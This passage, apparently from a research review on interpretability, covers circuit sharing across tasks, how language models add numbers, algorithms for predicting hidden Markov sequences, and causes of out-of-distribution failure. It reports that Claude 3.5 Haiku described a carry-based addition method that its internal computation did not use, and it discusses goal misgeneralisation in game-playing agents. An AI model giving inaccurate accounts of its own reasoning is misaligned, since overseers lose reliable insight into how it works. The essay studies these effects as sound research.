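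The most important 2% of heads for each task came to 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) were important for both tasks. Three of the others are content gatherers. The remaining four, which mattered only for names, are three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. But Merullo and colleagues note that in the smaller GPT-2, the circuit for deciding which number is greater shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

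GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but got only 49.6% right. Its inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The researchers needed the correct answer to make this edit, so the gain doesn't show that the model could solve the task by itself. But the mover heads responded as the circuit for names predicts, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing roughly three times as much to the answer.

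Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, so some of the overlap may come from producing the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, where shared components might weigh the evidence or just produce the "yes" or "no". In GPT-2 Medium, the heads that detect repetition also overlap, so copying can't explain all of the overlap. Still, the 2026 paper warns against assuming either that a circuit will carry over to a new setting or that it won't.

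### The same heads under two instructions

The same head may do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* with prompts that state which connections exist between three points, A, B and C. Depending on the instruction, the model must say either whether A leads to B and B to C, or whether A leads directly to C. If A leads to B and B to C, but A doesn't lead directly to C, the answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, although the facts are identical.

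They used five open-weight models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each, they followed three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. To measure how component i influences component j, they shifted i's output up and down along the direction that separates the two instructions, and computed

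I_ij = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 2δ,

where z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are j's positions along its own such direction after the two shifts, and δ is the size of each shift, here two standard deviations. If the upward shift puts j at 0.05 and the downward shift puts it at −0.03, the influence is 0.08/4 = 0.02. The table shows the influence of H1 in the smaller Falcon model.

| Influence of H1 on | Instruction: check the path | Instruction: check the direct connection |
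|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

The instruction changed the pattern of influence in all five models, but by different amounts. For the three heads alone, the angle between the two patterns was 0.5° in Gemma and 31° in Qwen. With the later residual stream included, Gemma's angle was about 34°. Mohapatra and Bassett report that the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance, which is how much each component contributes to the answer. But the later residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance pattern, which leaves little room for its angle to change. With only the heads included, they couldn't distinguish the difference between the two changes from zero in any model.

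In a second experiment, they changed the task without changing the instruction. Some prompts asked whether the connection in fact 1 was present, and others asked about the one in fact 2. They averaged the activations before layer 12 for each instruction and took the difference between the averages. They computed the averages only from prompts where both questions have the same answer, so that the difference wouldn't encode the answer. They then added the difference to the activations for prompts that asked about fact 1, starting at the number in the question. The facts come earlier in the prompt, so the edit didn't change the activations there.

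After the edits, Gemma and Qwen answered as if the prompt had asked about the other fact on all 512 prompts per model where the two answers differed, counting edits in both directions. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer. The edits also switched which fact the heads responded to. In Gemma, H3's average squared response to a change in fact 1 fell from 16.4 to 0.14, while its response to a change in fact 2 rose from 0.21 to 16.7. No single head controlled the result, since restoring either H2 or H3 to its original output undid less than 2% of the shift in the answer.

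This is strong causal evidence that an early task representation determines what later heads respond to. But H3 need not change its function. It might always pass on whichever fact the earlier layers selected, in which case the model runs one routine that takes the fact's number as input. Checking a path and checking a direct connection are more like two different algorithms, but the activation edit didn't switch between those.

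### Predicting how one head affects another

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether the way H3 responds to H2 depends on the task. They perturbed H2 in two directions, one for each fact, and recorded the change a_k in H2's output and the resulting change b_k in H3's output. From these they built a response map,

M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ / ‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ / ‖a₂‖²),

a matrix that turns any change in H2 into a predicted change in H3. Each prompt has one map without the task edit and one with it.

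If each head's output were a single number, the map would be a single rate. Suppose H3 changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in H2 before the edit, and by 0.1 after it. The average map has a rate of 0.3, so after the edit it predicts three times the actual change in H3, while the map for the edited state predicts it correctly. If the edit hadn't affected the rate, the two maps would be equally accurate.

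They replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and compared the resulting change in H3 with the predictions. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Prediction for H3 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current state | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current state instead of the average reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. The difference between these reductions doesn't measure how much more the task matters to Gemma's heads, because the maps fit Qwen poorly. Compared with predicting no change at all, the best map removes 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. So in Qwen, a linear map based on two directions misses most of what determines H3's response. The response might be nonlinear, or it might depend on changes in H2 that the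 two perturbations didn't cover. In both models, the researchers tested each map on the same prompt they built it from, so it is still unknown whether a map from one prompt predicts responses on another.

The researchers got a cleaner comparison after fine-tuning both models on similar problems. The prompt asked whether two connections were both present, so each mattered only if the other was there. They made the same change to H2 whether or not the connection could affect the answer, so any difference in H3's response can't come from H2. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the connection could affect the answer. In Gemma, however, the effect beyond that of random changes came from only one of the two connections.

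### What an average from one task can hide

Most circuit studies search within a single task, so they can miss components whose output is the same throughout that task, as Kaarel and his co-author described in their 2024 LessWrong post. To test a component, researchers often replace its output with its average over the task's own dataset. Suppose a component outputs 1 when a sentence calls for a name, and 0 otherwise. Every sentence in the dataset calls for a name, so the average is 1. The ablation replaces 1 with 1, and the component seems irrelevant even if the whole circuit depends on it. If the average came from ordinary text, where perhaps one sentence in a hundred calls for a name, it would be 0.01, and the ablation would remove the signal. Patching in the component's output from another prompt for the same task also replaces 1 with 1.

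The objection applies to the comparison by Merullo and colleagues. In the colour task, the prompts they patched between differed only in which object the question was about. The 78% overlap therefore covers the steps that vary within each task, and any component that recognises the task would be missing from both circuits. One of their controls suggests that such a component exists. When they stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random choice among the three colours would give. The model was apparently still choosing among colours, so something else must have carried the information that the answer should be a colour, possibly from the worked example.

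A study avoids the objection only if it compares activations from different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett's task edit does this because it is the difference between two instructions. The standard search for function vector heads also does this, because it patches activations from prompts that reveal the task into prompts that don't.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give another example in Anthropic's online interpretability journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. They edited features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Features are learned units that each tend to respond to a recognisable property of the text. The researchers suppressed features for antonyms and activated features for synonyms from another prompt. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model then gave a synonym in the right language. They could also change the word or the output language separately,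 so the model represents the operation, the word and the language in parts that can be recombined. But the edit worked only when the synonym features were about four times as active as on an ordinary prompt, so these features may be only part of what normally selects the operation.

Tasks are hard to compare because they usually have different prompts. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) addresses this with prompts that contain the same expression as an arithmetic problem but don't require a calculation. Comparing the circuits for the two kinds of prompt shows whether a circuit depends on the calculation or just on the presence of numbers. Patching from one kind into the other would target the components that determine whether the model calculates.

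### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Unlike people, language models that can add 44 and 22 often can't add forty-four and twenty-two. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 problems in four formats. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

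For each format, they ranked the MLP units by importance and called the top 1% the circuit. They estimated importance with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching, so they didn't have to patch every unit separately. They measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Overlap with digits averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the units in each circuit are shared.

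Models with more overlap between digits and English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. Within a model, answers were more often right when the problem engaged the digit circuit more strongly. When a problem in words hardly engaged the circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, but when it did engage the circuit, the model could still fail for other reasons. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted errors about as well as the circuit measure in English and better in the other two languages, so the circuit measure is mainly useful for what it suggests about the cause of errors.

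The patching used pairs of prompts that differed only in sign, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. This can reveal a unit that distinguishes addition from subtraction, but not one that responds to all arithmetic in the same way. A model may fail on problems in Italian because it doesn't recognise them as arithmetic, and this method might miss the units responsible.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a similar pattern across symbols, code and word problems. The proportion of neurons shared by all three formats was highest among a small number of top-ranked neurons and fell as the researchers included more. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, alongside others specific to each format. But as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge, showing that two formats engage the same units doesn't establish which algorithm those units carry out.

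### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues looked for that algorithm by drawing attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the result. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that responds to 6 and 9 as the final digits leads to a feature for sums ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The two paths combine to give 95.

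Both paths are needed to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the right one. An estimate of 92 gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1 because the estimate already includes the effect of the carry.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The attribution graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers explain that the model learns to describe methods from explanations in its training data but learns to add through a separate process, and nothing forces the two to match. The description is partly right, since the graph also contains the memorised sum of 6 and 9. The main mismatch is the carry,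 which the graph doesn't show. Attribution graphs don't explain how attention heads choose where to attend, so this graph is better evidence for the paths it contains than for the absence of a carry.

The model also uses its addition table outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

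So one small part of an algorithm serves tasks that look very different. In each case, something must first determine that addition is needed and which numbers to add. This selection at run time would explain why a citation triggers arithmetic, but Lindsey and colleagues leave it to future work.

They can partly explain how the model uses the result. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, lead it to use 9 as an intermediate result and output 27. In this example, selection affects how the model uses a sum it has already computed. This is closer to the parity network that computes several results and selects among them at the end than to a classifier that turns on a single circuit.

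### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition very differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the activations represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

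where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, hence the name. On the circle with T = 10, all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. On the circle with T = 100, each number has its own point, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart.

To test the description, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix for a. In the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation of a. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix hurt performance about as much as removing the entire activation.

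"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that language models add by rotation, like the clock algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices representing the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

For 36 + 59, the last digits are at 216° and 324° on the circle with T = 10. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95.

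Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs combine the two helices using the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, but they couldn't isolate this step. The pizza algorithm therefore remains a possible alternative, as it was in the small networks. Their experiments support circular representations of numbers more strongly than the use of these formulas.

### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

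Nikankin and colleagues (2024) give a third account, calling the method a "bag of heuristics". As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, specific neurons implement heuristics for arithmetic, and there is no definite algorithm. For example, one neuron could raise the score of every number ending in 5 when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and another could raise the scores of all numbers between 90 and 100. Both would raise the score of 95, although neither neuron adds the inputs.

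Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two papers describe different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how activations represent numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues describe what neurons do with them. The line and the large circle encode a number's rough size, and the circle with T = 10 encodes its last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compute these two things in parallel. A neuron that reads the T = 10 circle near 180° would respond to sums ending in 5, and one could just as well call it a heuristic. In GPT-J, the inputs to the most important neurons vary periodically with the two numbers and their sum, with the same periods as the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with fitted periodic functions, the model kept about 75% of the performance it gets from the same neurons with their real inputs.

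The accounts do conflict about how the two last digits combine. A rotation treats every pair of digits the same way, while a table needs a separate entry for each pair. Ablating the table entry for 6 and 9 should therefore mainly harm sums with those digits, whereas damaging a rotation mechanism should harm sums of every kind. The edit that changed 1995 to 1998 fits a table, but it is one example in one model. Nobody has isolated the same step in GPT-J.

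The answer may also differ between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that a model could combine rotation with other methods. All three of their models treat a number below 100 as one token, but Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must combine the digits first and use a partly different algorithm.

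### Algorithms for hidden Markov models

Researchers studying addition mostly started from the components and worked towards an algorithm. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead started with a list of known algorithms and looked for each one's intermediate results in the activations.

Their task was to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. For example, someone might roll either die A or die B and occasionally swap them without saying so. The die in use is the hidden state, and the rolls are the observations. Predicting the next roll requires estimating which die is in use now, so recent rolls matter more than old ones. The researchers gave sequences from 75 such processes, with no description of the process, to 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As the sequences got longer, the predictions generally approached those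 of an ideal Bayesian predictor that knows all the probabilities.

They compared the models with several algorithms. One standard method, which estimates the parameters of the hidden process directly, did much better on short sequences than the language models, so they ruled it out. Three candidates remained:

- A linear n-gram predictor adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols.
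- A nonlinear n-gram predictor has a separate contribution for every combination of the last n symbols. With four symbols and n = 4, it needs 256 of these, while the linear version needs 16.
- A spectral predictor counts how often single symbols, pairs and triples occur, and uses the counts to track the hidden state.

No candidate algorithm matched the models' predictions in every process and at every length. Dai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement all three, so the architecture doesn't show which one the models use either. They then trained linear probes on Qwen3-1.7B to read each algorithm's current state from the directions in which the activations vary most. To test whether the model used this state, they patched in activations from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction moved towards the one implied by that sequence's state.

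Probing and patching often gave different results. In one kind of process, the hidden state changed slowly and the observations were noisy, so a good prediction had to draw on a long history. A probe could decode the ideal estimate of the hidden state from the first three layers, but patching there did not have the intended effect, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation at the patched position. This may be because later layers can still read the original sequence from the other positions.

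A predictor that uses only the last symbol gave a similar result. Probes could read its state both in this process and in one where the last symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, but patching that state steered the model only in the second process, where it worked almost as well as patching the ideal estimate. Across both processes, patching the state of an n-gram predictor had the strongest effect of the three algorithms tested.

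Dai and colleagues conclude that the model uses different representations for different processes, which would mean it selects between algorithms at run time. But a single algorithm could produce the same pattern by estimating from each sequence how much each symbol contributes. When the last symbol is nearly all that matters, an n-gram predictor gives it almost all the weight and so behaves like a predictor that ignores the other symbols.

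The comparison between algorithms also favours n-grams. The researchers patched an intermediate result for the spectral method, an estimate of the hidden state, but for the n-gram method they patched the scores for the next symbol, which are already the prediction. Patching in a prediction should change the output whichever algorithm the model used. The learned contributions of past symbols would be more specific evidence of an n-gram algorithm. Probes could read these from Qwen3-1.7B, most accurately in the early and late layers, but that doesn't show that the model uses them.

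The mismatch between probing and patching was clearest in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly. A probe could read the ideal estimate of the hidden state accurately, but patching failed completely, even when it replaced the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation after the last layer gives the model's normal output for the other sequence. If that output doesn't match the ideal prediction, the model fails to turn the readable estimate into the right answer even without patching.

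## How task representations bear on failure outside the training distribution

A transformer can sort every short list correctly and still fail on long ones. Its wrong outputs alone don't show why, because several causes that call for different remedies can produce the same wrong answer. An experimenter can help tell these causes apart by checking whether the network represented the right task when it failed.

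### Four causes of one wrong answer

Suppose a prompt pairs English words with the French for their opposites, as in "hot: froid, tall: petit, early:". The right answer is "tard" (late), but the model answers "tôt" (early). This error has at least four possible explanations.

| Failure | What happens in the model | Internal test that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task selected | It represents "translate into French" | The activations match those for translation, and removing that component gives "tard" |
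| Right task represented too weakly | It represents "French opposite", but too faintly to affect the answer | The activations have the right direction but less strength than on successful prompts, and restoring the usual strength gives "tard" |
| Right task, broken algorithm | It should find "late" and then translate it, but the first step fails for this word | The task representation is normal, the intermediate result "late" is missing, and inserting it gives "tard" |
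| No stored task fits, and the model learns none | It never learned to combine opposites with translation, and falls back on translation | The activations match no task that would give the right answers, even after many examples |

An edit can correct the model's answer without showing whether the signal for the wrong task was too strong or the signal for the right task was too weak. Suppose the model gives the French opposite only if its signal for opposites is at least 3 and also stronger than its signal for translation. On successful prompts, the two signals are 5 and 1. They might be 5 and 7 when the translation signal is too strong, and 2 and 1 when the opposites signal is too weak. Adding 4 to the opposites signal corrects both failures. Removing the translation signal corrects only the first, so the experimenter needs to try both edits, and to measure the signals before either.

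An edit can correct a network's output without fixing the broken algorithm. In the sorting networks, forcing attention onto a number often made the network output that number, so an edit could produce the right number without improving how the network searches. A vector trained by gradient descent may also make a model do a task that the model never represents on its own. A failed edit is also inconclusive, since the experimenter may have edited the wrong layer or position.

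### Choosing between families of functions

Tasks made of simple functions allow a clearer test, because the experimenter knows exactly what the network was trained on. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers from scratch on prompts that list inputs x with their outputs f(x), to predict the output for one more input. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on two families of functions at once, then tested them on functions from neither family.

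In one experiment, a transformer was trained on two families of linear functions of 20 inputs. All 20 coefficients were non-zero in the dense family, but only two were in the sparse family. The prompt had 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients exactly. The transformer did almost as well on each family as one trained only on that family, even though it had to infer the family from the prompt. For functions with about four non-zero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two single-family transformers.

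A second experiment, with straight lines and cosine waves, is evidence against the idea that the network can blend families, which that result might suggest. The transformer fitted lines and waves well separately. On weighted sums of the two, its predictions were reasonable when one dominated and erratic when both contributed substantially. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

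The most obvious explanation for the network's failure on the sum of a line and a wave is that none of its stored tasks fits. An ideal Bayesian predictor with only lines and waves in its prior would also fail on such a sum, so the failure doesn't require a fault in how the network selects a family. But Yadlowsky and colleagues didn't investigate the mechanism, and a network that represents both families and combines them badly could also make erratic predictions.

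### Falling back on the closest family

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, proposed that a transformer given examples of an unfamiliar function fits them as well as it can using the kinds of function it saw in training. They trained separate GPT-2 models on three families of functions (linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks) and tested each model on the other two families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the training family to the examples in the prompt. With enough examples, the transformer's error came close to that of the fitted model.

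The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also shared a known weakness of regression. Their error on unfamiliar functions was especially high when the number of examples equalled the number of coefficients, here 20. A case with one coefficient shows why. If the only example is an input of 0.1 with an output of 1, a line through the origin must have a slope of 10, so it predicts 20 for an input of 2. Further examples would correct the slope. The shared weakness is hard to explain unless the transformers were doing something close to regression.

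A transformer trained on all three families did about as well on four new kinds of function, including cubics and square roots, as the best of the three specialists. Wang and colleagues also analysed what an ideal predictor would do after training on a mixture of noisy linear tasks. For two training tasks A and B, it would use the odds

odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × exp(Ψ_x + Ψ_f),

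where Ψ_x is positive if the prompt's inputs look more like those of A, and Ψ_f is positive if A's function fits the outputs better. If the tasks start out equally probable, with Ψ_x = 2 and Ψ_f = −1, the odds are e, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of A, although B fits the outputs better. So familiar-looking inputs can lead to the wrong task even in an ideal predictor. The formula doesn't show that a trained transformer computes these odds.

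Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, showed signs of the same tendency. The prompt gave examples of a familiar task, such as naming antonyms, with the letters of every answer reversed. For "hot", the right answer would be "dloc", but the model was more likely to reverse the query and give "toh". It may have selected simple reversal as the task, or it may have represented both steps and failed to carry out the first. The accuracies can't distinguish these explanations, but checking whether the activations represent the word "cold" might.

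In another test, Llama-3-8B had to learn from the prompt a random linear map that assigned words to ten labels. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but much higher when the same words and labels recurred in the prompt and it only had to look them up. A GPT-2 model trained on the task could do it, so the task isn't too hard for a transformer. Wang and colleagues conclude that success with made-up labels, which researchers sometimes cite as evidence of task learning, may only require a familiar classification and a lookup. Results from their small transformers support this. After training on many labels, these models could handle new ones, but only if the underlying function came from a familiar family.

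### How broad training has to be

The failure on sums partly reflects what Yadlowsky and colleagues left out of training. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two GPT-2 models on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One model also trained on sums of sin x and sin 2x, and the other on multiples of sin 3x, so that both had the same number of function families. The researchers then tested both models on the remaining sums of two functions and on the sum of all four.

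After 30 to 40 examples, the model that had seen one kind of sum had an average squared error of 0.0017 on these six combinations, compared with 0.051 for the model that had seen none. The exception was sin x plus cos x, where both did well and the model without sums did slightly better. Training on one combination therefore improved performance on most of the others. The network may have learned addition as a separate operation, or it may have learned to fit all four waves at once, with one coefficient for each, and no longer need to select a family. Zhang and colleagues infer generalisation from errors, which are consistent with both explanations. They report that LLaMA-3, fine-tuned on the same kind of problem, also struggled with combinations if its training included none, so pretraining on text didn't supply the missing ability.

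In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of training tasks continuously. Each task was a linear function with ten coefficients, which one can picture as an arrow from the centre of a ten-dimensional sphere to its surface. They trained transformers only on tasks whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on tasks from all over the sphere.

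With a limit below about 120°, the transformers specialised, doing well within the training range and worse outside it. With a higher limit, they generalised, doing about equally well everywhere. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the change came at about 135°. An ideal Bayesian predictor that knew the training range would give no weight to arrows outside it. The general transformers did better on new tasks because they hadn't learned this solution. On familiar tasks with few examples, the specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the range, while the general ones performed much like it.

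How well a model handles new tasks depends on the number of training tasks as well as their range. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each and found three regimes. Some models handled only the tasks they had seen, some also handled new tasks within the training range, and some handled new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

The 120° threshold is two-thirds of the maximum angle, but in ten dimensions about 94% of the sphere's surface lies within 120° of any given direction, and more than 99% lies within 135°. The most distant test tasks were still almost 60° from any training task. The transformers therefore extrapolated a long way in angle, but only after training had covered nearly all of the space.

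These studies rely mainly on error curves. In the toy networks of Yan and colleagues, new tasks occupy a separate subspace, which suggests a test based on internal activations. If a network's activations on a new task stay among those for the training tasks, the network is probably falling back on a familiar task. If they leave the training tasks' subspace in a consistent direction, it may be learning the new one.

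### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In function fitting, a network's predictions get worse outside its training range, but a game-playing agent can remain skilful and pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

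This failure arose because training could not select between "get the coin" and "get to the end", which earned the same rewards. The agent's behaviour doesn't show how the network represents its goal. The network might represent the end of the level as a destination, or it might have only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. The agent would behave differently in these two cases if the end of the level were on the left. Its behaviour also doesn't show whether it represents the coin at all.

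A later study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), did look inside such an agent, which had been trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. The agent therefore had a usable representation of the cheese, even though it often headed for the corner instead. The researchers conclude that it pursues several goals depending on context. That resembles competition between tasks more than a single wrong goal, but it isn't evidence about the agent in the coin game. These agents are also small and old by now.

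### Shared heuristics

A network could contain one subnetwork that generalises and another that relies on a shortcut, and fail when the second determines its output. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested this idea in *The Heuristic Core* by studying BERT, a language model from 2018, after fine-tuning on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share words, but this shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

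"The Heuristic Core" reports that pruning a single fine-tuned model in different ways produced subnetworks that were about equally accurate on data like its training data but generalised very differently. The subnetworks were not separate, competing solutions, because they all shared a set of attention heads, called the heuristic core, that emerge early in training and compute shallow features. The model seems to generalise by adding further heads that use the core's outputs.

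If this is right, a model that seems to have selected a bad algorithm has sometimes failed to complete a better one. Removing the heuristic heads would break the better algorithm, which depends on them. An experimenter who finds a shortcut active during a failure therefore can't conclude that the shortcut caused the failure without checking whether it is also active when the model succeeds.

### Misreading a task or executing it badly

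Two studies from 2026 separate misunderstanding from poor execution without looking at activations. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examined two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both had been fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks, and the researchers tested them on 90 others with 74 different instructions. One annotator then put each failing instruction into one of four categories for each policy.

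| Category | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Poor execution | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

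The proportions are very similar, but they depend on one person's interpretation of what the robot did. When the robot takes the bowl in the middle of the image, the policy might be representing "middle" in the wrong frame of reference, or it might be ignoring the word and reaching for a bowl that appeared often in training. Editing the representation of the instruction should change the robot's choice in the first case but have little effect in the second.

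To address poor execution, a person watched a failure and wrote a correction such as "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s", which a language model turned into a brief push added to the policy's movements. Replaying these corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on the fine-tuning tasks and 33 of 328 on the new tasks. Many failures on the new tasks were of other kinds, and the researchers wrote corrections for only four of the 13 instructions in the execution category.

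In this experiment, one correction for a task with a microwave rescued 5 of 9 failed attempts, but when Kwon and colleagues applied it to attempts that had succeeded, 8 of 41 failed. The rescues alone would therefore be misleading, because the correction wasn't a general cure for whatever caused the failures. In simulation, the researchers wrote corrections only for failures labelled as poor execution, so the simulated results cannot show that other kinds of failure are beyond repair. On a real robot, two tasks whose failures the researchers attribute to planning still had no successes in 30 attempts with a correction.

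*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same distinction in messages from one language model to another. For example, one receiver may take "prioritise urgent cases" to mean severe symptoms and another may take it to mean time pressure. To measure misreading, the researchers showed the receiver the message with a description of the intended task, several similar tasks and the option "none of these". They repeated this six times with different wording. In a separate run, the receiver carried out the task without seeing the options.

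The correct task came from the benchmark, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's judgement of the behaviour. The rate of misreading differed between receivers by a factor of 4 to 13. Rewriting messages according to the predicted risk reduced misreading by 44% compared with the originals, mostly through changes that helped every receiver. But the list of options could help a model recognise a task it wouldn't have worked out alone. And because reading and execution happened in separate runs, a correct choice from the list doesn't guarantee that the model interpreted the task the same way when it failed.

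### Right in the probe, wrong in the output

Internal evidence seems to offer a more direct way to separate the two. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models problems in which actions change the state of a small world. In one kind of problem, the model has to find what no sequence of actions can make true. They also gave Qwen3.5 models proposed answers, trained a linear probe on the activations to predict whether each answer was valid, and compared the probe's predictions with the models' own judgements.

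The probe was right in 66% of cases and the models in 50%. Both were wrong in 18% of cases, and in another 32% the probe was right but the model was wrong. The researchers call that 32% externalisation failures, meaning that the model contained the information but its output didn't reflect it.

The figures support this only weakly. If the probe and the model were right independently of each other, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases, almost exactly the 32% observed. The 32% therefore doesn't point to a particular set of problems where the model's activations encoded the answer. The probe may also combine information that the model never combines itself. The result for predicting the state after an action is more convincing, with the probe reaching 88%. The activations clearly contain useful information in that case, but only an intervention could show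 why the output doesn't reflect it.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence about which step fails. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B which states were reachable, its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to list these states, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. Irrelevant text of the same length didn't change accuracy. The model could often use a complete list that it couldn't produce, which fits a faulty algorithm better than a misunderstood task. However, a complete list leaves the model little of the problem to solve, so the improvement doesn't show how it normally tries to solve it.

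### Predicting failure from causal variables

If a network succeeds because it computes a certain intermediate result, an error in that result should predict failure. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods start with a known algorithm for the task and familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.

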